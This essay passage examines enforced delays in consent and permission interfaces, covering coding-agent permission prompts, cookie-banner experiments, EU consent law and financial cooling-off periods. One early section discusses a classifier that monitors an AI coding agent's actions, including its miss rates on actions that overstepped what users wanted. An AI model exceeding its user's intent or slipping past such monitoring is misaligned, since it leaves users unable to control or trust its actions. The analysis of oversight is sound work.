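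Many users no longer answer prompts at all. By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let it run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Developers who find an instant prompt tiresome will like a five-second one even less, so adding a lockout to every prompt could push more people to turn prompts off and leave them less protected than before.

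Asking about larger decisions may hold attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which batch many steps into one approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, since people may reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because they spotted a danger. A plan also can't list a harmful command that the agent decides on later.

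### A hundred pauses a day or five

A developer who approves 100 actions a day, each with a five-second lockout, waits a total of 500 seconds, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds, a day. If only the five riskiest actions have a lockout, the daily wait is 25 seconds.

How much protection the waiting buys depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Let *d* be the length of the lockout, *r* the share of paused actions that are dangerous, and *g* the amount by which the pause raises the chance of stopping one. The waiting time for each additional dangerous action stopped is then

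*d* / (*r* × *g*).

Assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so the developer meets one every ten working days, and that a pause raises the chance of catching it by 10 percentage points. Assume also that the five riskiest actions each day include 90% of the dangerous ones, so *r* is 1.8% for those five, compared with 0.1% for all actions.

| | Pause on all 100 | Pause on the riskiest five |
|---|---|---|
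| Waiting time per day | 8 min 20 s | 25 s |
| Waiting time per year (230 working days) | 32 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Waiting time per extra dangerous action stopped | 14 hours | 46 minutes |

The hospital dialog took 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented. Under these assumptions, pausing on every action would take about nine times as long for each dangerous action stopped, and pausing selectively would take about half as long. Selective pausing would stop 10% fewer dangerous actions if *g* stayed the same, but *g* would probably be higher, because the developer would not be used to the pause and would have good reason to think that a paused action needed checking.

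This advantage also depends on whether the other 95 actions still need a click. If they do, the developer keeps practising the habit all day, and the lockout has to interrupt it. If those actions run without asking, the habit has little chance to form, but nobody reviews them.

The designer also needs a way to find the riskiest five. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one approach. Without asking, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project, where the developer can review and undo the changes. An automated classifier checks the remaining actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4%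 but raised the share of missed actions to 17%.

Anthropic built the classifier to block actions, and blocking one by mistake can disrupt the agent's work. A mistaken lockout delays the work by only five seconds, so the more cautious first stage would suit a lockout better. It would pause eight or nine ordinary actions out of 100. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a test of this arrangement or any other delay, so it is unknown whether developers would read the paused requests. They might also assume that actions without a pause are safe and become even less careful about the ones the filter missed.

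Selective friction is harder to apply to data sharing because the risk depends partly on the person. A hospital could reasonably add a pause when a request includes psychiatric notes and leave it out for step counts, but some patients would worry more about the step counts. The hospital also can't control how many other prompts a patient has clicked through that day.

Asking for consent once for all websites would reduce the number of pauses people face. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) compares cookie choices made separately on each site with a single choice made in the browser. People would see a pause before the browser's question too rarely to get used to it, and waiting ten seconds once would be a minor inconvenience. But their answer would also apply to sites they had never heard of, so a careless click would do more damage than it does on a single site's cookie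 banner.

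## When an enforced delay serves the person who consents

A law that required pauses in consent interfaces would make everyone wait, including people a pause can't help. The weak results on consent screens make such a law harder to defend. But its supporters mainly argue that, in fairness, the company asking for consent already controls the screen and should have to show that the person's agreement means something.

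### Making the company show that people understood

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, has developed this argument with several co-authors. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, he and Benesch argue that the drive to remove friction for the sake of efficiency has hidden social costs, and they count a time delay among the simplest forms of friction. A company that has made Accept the easiest option on the screen can hardly object that a pause would interfere with free choice. A pause also lets people who want to share their data do so five seconds later, whereas a ban on collecting the data would stop them.

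Frischmann and Vardi (2025) make a more ambitious argument, based on autonomy, in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*. They argue that digital interfaces train people to click on cue, and they want to abolish one-click contracts. If a click is only a trained response, interrupting it doesn't override a decision, because the person hasn't made one.

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) turn this into a legal standard called demonstrably informed consent. An agreement would count only if the company had reliable evidence that the person had understood the consequential terms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies to be able to prove consent. But as Ma and colleagues point out, companies mostly have to prove that the person agreed, not that they understood particular terms. A record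 of a click may be enough to prove agreement, even though it doesn't show whether the person understood the terms.

Frischmann and Vardi's standard would also make firms teach people what contract terms mean, whereas contract law generally expects people to read what they sign. In her Jotwell review of their article, Nancy Kim notes that this would make it more costly for firms to add terms just because they can. Users might therefore benefit from shorter contracts even if they learned little from the lessons. Frischmann and Rajtmajer consider the cost manageable, since companies already teach and test their own staff in online ethics training.

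A timed lockout would not meet this standard, because it shows only that five seconds passed. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, most of the parents failed the quiz even when timers kept them on each page. The argument therefore supports teaching people and checking what they learned, with a timer used at most to keep them on the page while they learn.

### Who pays for the wait

An enforced delay takes time from people who have already made up their minds and gives them nothing in return. In the medical-data experiment by Leimstädtner and colleagues, the waiting came to about 2 minutes and 42 seconds for each person whose value discrepancy score changed. That wait would be trivial if each change had kept someone's psychiatric notes from their insurer, but the average score barely moved.

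An enforced wait can also be mildly insulting. A patient who has wanted to donate their records since a relative's illness has thought about it far longer than any countdown lasts. The argument that a delay supports autonomy doesn't apply to that patient, and the interface can't distinguish them from someone clicking by habit.

A five-second delay also burdens some people more than others. Someone filling in a form on a library computer with a time limit has less time to spare than someone at home, and a fixed delay suits some disabled users badly. A comprehension test could be more unequal still. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 11.8% of parents with no more than a high-school education passed the quiz at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. If agreement depended on passing, a company would turn away less educated parents more often, however much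 they wanted the service. Supporters would reply that the company could write simpler terms, but it could also write an easier quiz, so somebody would have to check the quizzes.

Another worry is that people will be blamed for what they consent to. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent moves burdens from firms to individuals, who must gather information, decide well and live with the results if they don't. Boyack, in *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*, reports other scholars' argument that knowing the terms barely protects consumers, because they have no power to change them. A patient who learns that the only nearby hospital shares records with a data broker can agree or go without care. Proof of understanding might even make that patient's position worse, because it's hard to claim that a term was hidden after answering a quiz question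 about it.

Limits on what companies may ask for can solve this problem, but a better pause doesn't. In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger (2024) describes a 2023 ruling against Meta, Facebook's owner, in which the EU's highest court found that platforms were breaking the GDPR by making access conditional on far-reaching use of people's data. A rule like that protects people who never read what they agree to. Demonstrably informed consent would be most useful alongside such limits, for choices on which reasonable people differ.

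### Bright patterns

A legislator might agree with all this and still want friction, but only on the Accept button, because most screens already push people towards accepting. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a screen pushes people towards refusing, in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*.

Researchers told people in Britain that the study was about first impressions of eight news websites. Each site opened with a cookie request, and the requests used every combination of three features: an answer selected in advance, an answer coloured blue, and an answer hidden behind a "Manage options" button. In the first experiment, with 228 people, the features favoured agreeing to tracking, as "dark patterns" do. In the second, with 255 different people, they favoured refusing, and the researchers called them "bright patterns".

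| | Features favoured agreeing | Features favoured refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests people agreed to | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| People who didn't give the same answer every time | 4.0% | 36.1% |
| Requests people said they had read completely | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Requests people said they hadn't read at all | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Choices people remembered wrongly | 2.6% | 15.3% |

Agreement was about 41 percentage points lower in the second experiment than in the first, although people reported reading no more. In the second experiment, preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "Agree" behind the extra menu multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour made no clear difference. The dark patterns had no clear effect in the first experiment, probably because nearly everyone agreed even when the request had none of the three features.

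The last row of the table suggests that some refusals were as thoughtless as the agreements they replaced. This isn't conclusive, because people who always agreed could get the memory question right without remembering anything. People also felt slightly more in control when one answer was hidden behind "Manage options", whichever answer it was, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a screen respects someone's choice.

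Graßl and colleagues used an extra menu rather than a timer, but both make one answer slower to give. They warn that bright patterns may produce the same unreflective behaviour as dark ones. Someone who thinks less tracking is good for everybody might accept that, but they should then defend the design as a policy of reducing tracking rather than claim that it makes people think.

### Delaying Accept, Refuse or both

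A simple model shows how much a delay could steer people even if nobody used it to think. Let *v* be the longest time, in seconds, that a visitor would wait in order to accept instead of refusing. For a visitor who prefers to refuse, *v* is negative. If a site delays Accept by *a* seconds and Refuse by *r* seconds, a visitor who knows about both delays will accept when

*v* > *a* − *r*.

Only the difference between the delays matters, so equal delays steer nobody, however long they are.

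In a hypothetical group of 100 visitors, 35 would wait more than five seconds to accept, 25 would wait that long to refuse, and 40 wouldn't wait that long for either. With no delay, 30 of those 40 press Accept and 10 press Refuse. The table shows what a five-second delay does.

| Screen | Accept | Refuse | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 65 | 35 | None |
| Delay on Accept only | 35 | 65 | 2 min 55 s |
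| Delay on Refuse only | 75 | 25 | 2 min 5 s |
| Delay on both | 65 | 35 | 8 min 20 s |

Delaying only Accept turns a large majority for sharing into an equally large majority against it, without changing anyone's opinion. Delaying only Refuse changes fewer people's choices, because most hurried visitors were already accepting. Delaying both doesn't change the totals but takes the most time.

Real visitors often discover a delay only after pressing a button, so the delay would steer them less at first and more as they learned which answer was faster. Some would also close the page instead of waiting.

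There is still a reasonable argument for delaying only Accept, because acceptance can be harder to undo than refusal. A visitor who refuses can usually agree later, but a company that has passed on someone's location history can't easily get it back. The argument is weaker when the request comes only once, as it might for a patient about to leave hospital.

### How European law treats the three screens

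Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". People must also be able to refuse without detriment and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate law, applies the same standard to tracking cookies.

Delaying only the Refuse option is the hardest design to reconcile with these conditions. At the end of 2021, France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took several clicks and accepting took one. In 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on deceptive design in social media. They describe a pattern called "longer than necessary", in which people must take more steps to protect their data than to give it away. A timer adds seconds instead of steps, but it discourages people in much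 the same way. Making people wait to withdraw consent they gave instantly would plainly break the rule that withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

Delaying only Accept is easier to defend, because the GDPR doesn't entitle a company to a quick yes. Someone who waits five seconds to agree has, if anything, signalled consent more clearly. The main obstacle is a passage quoted by Graßl and colleagues, which says that a request for consent must be "not unnecessarily disruptive". Whether a delay is necessary depends on whether it achieves anything, and a company would find it hard to show that a bare countdown on a cookie banner does.

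Delaying both answers raises the same problem and also slows down people who want to protect their data. It treats the two answers alike, so it isn't deceptive in the way a delay on Refuse is. A regulator might accept it for a rare and serious request, such as one for medical records, but object to it on a news site. These are predictions from the general rules, and a court might weigh a few seconds differently.

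### Fewer requests instead of slower ones

The EU is revising its cookie rules, mainly to make refusal quick and repeated requests rarer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that people be able to refuse with a "single-click button" (quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A button that needs one click but doesn't work for five seconds might satisfy that wording, though the same sentence also requires refusal to be easy. According to RTÉ, Commissioner Michael McGrath said sites would have to respect a person's choice for six months. The Commission also wanted sites to obey an automatic signal from the browser, so people could state their choice once.

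The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council removed the browser signal and cut to four months the time a site must wait after a refusal before asking again. The Council also listed six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, including measuring adverts matched only to the page. It would still require single-click refusal, according to *What to Know About the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus Package*, a guide from Usercentrics, which sells consent software.

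None of this is law yet. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council. The browser signal may return. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, calls it one of the few parts of the proposal that would simplify life for consumers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, supports the aim of making refusals last but wants strict conditions on the signals so that they don't become a new way to track people.

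The Council's four-month rule also imposes a delay, but it makes the company wait before asking again. Someone who refuses cookies on 50 sites they visit regularly could face up to 150 repeat requests a year under this rule, and up to 100 under a six-month rule. If every site obeyed a browser signal, they might face hardly any. Graßl and colleagues also favour a single browser setting, and conclude that the law should use consent "wisely and sparingly". For cookies, a browser setting seems a better remedy than a countdown.

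The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design in consumer markets more broadly. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, so any new duties are probably years away.

American courts might strike down a law that requires a delay. Frischmann and Benesch see the First Amendment as a major obstacle to almost any regulation of interface design. They propose treating friction like existing limits on when and how people may speak, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night. Courts accept these limits more readily when they don't depend on what anyone says.

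### Delays of a day or more

Regulators have required much longer waits for financial decisions. In February 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a 24-hour cooling-off period for risky investments such as peer-to-peer loans, and extended the rule to cryptoassets that October. When someone new to a firm asked to see an offer they could act on, the firm had to wait at least a day before showing it. The wait came before the person could invest, unlike a lockout that begins after they press Confirm.

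The effect of the day's wait alone would be difficult to measure, because the same rules also introduced risk warnings and a test of whether the investment was appropriate for the customer, and demand for cryptoassets rises and falls with their price. Counting the people who gave up wouldn't show what the wait achieved, since some of them might have understood the risk and just lost interest.

Under French law, mortgage borrowers can't validly accept a lender's offer until ten days after receiving it, even if they are certain. This compulsory delay protects them from pressure as well as from their own haste, though it looks paternalistic. If borrowers could waive it, it would do little good, because a lender in a hurry could ask every borrower to do so.

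A day also gives people time to do things they can't do in ten seconds, such as asking a relative, comparing another offer or sleeping on it. A hospital could give patients the research form the day before it asks for an answer, with a phone number for questions. A patient who felt awkward refusing a doctor at the bedside could decide after the doctor had left. Patients who had already decided would lose almost nothing, because they could get on with their day in the meantime.
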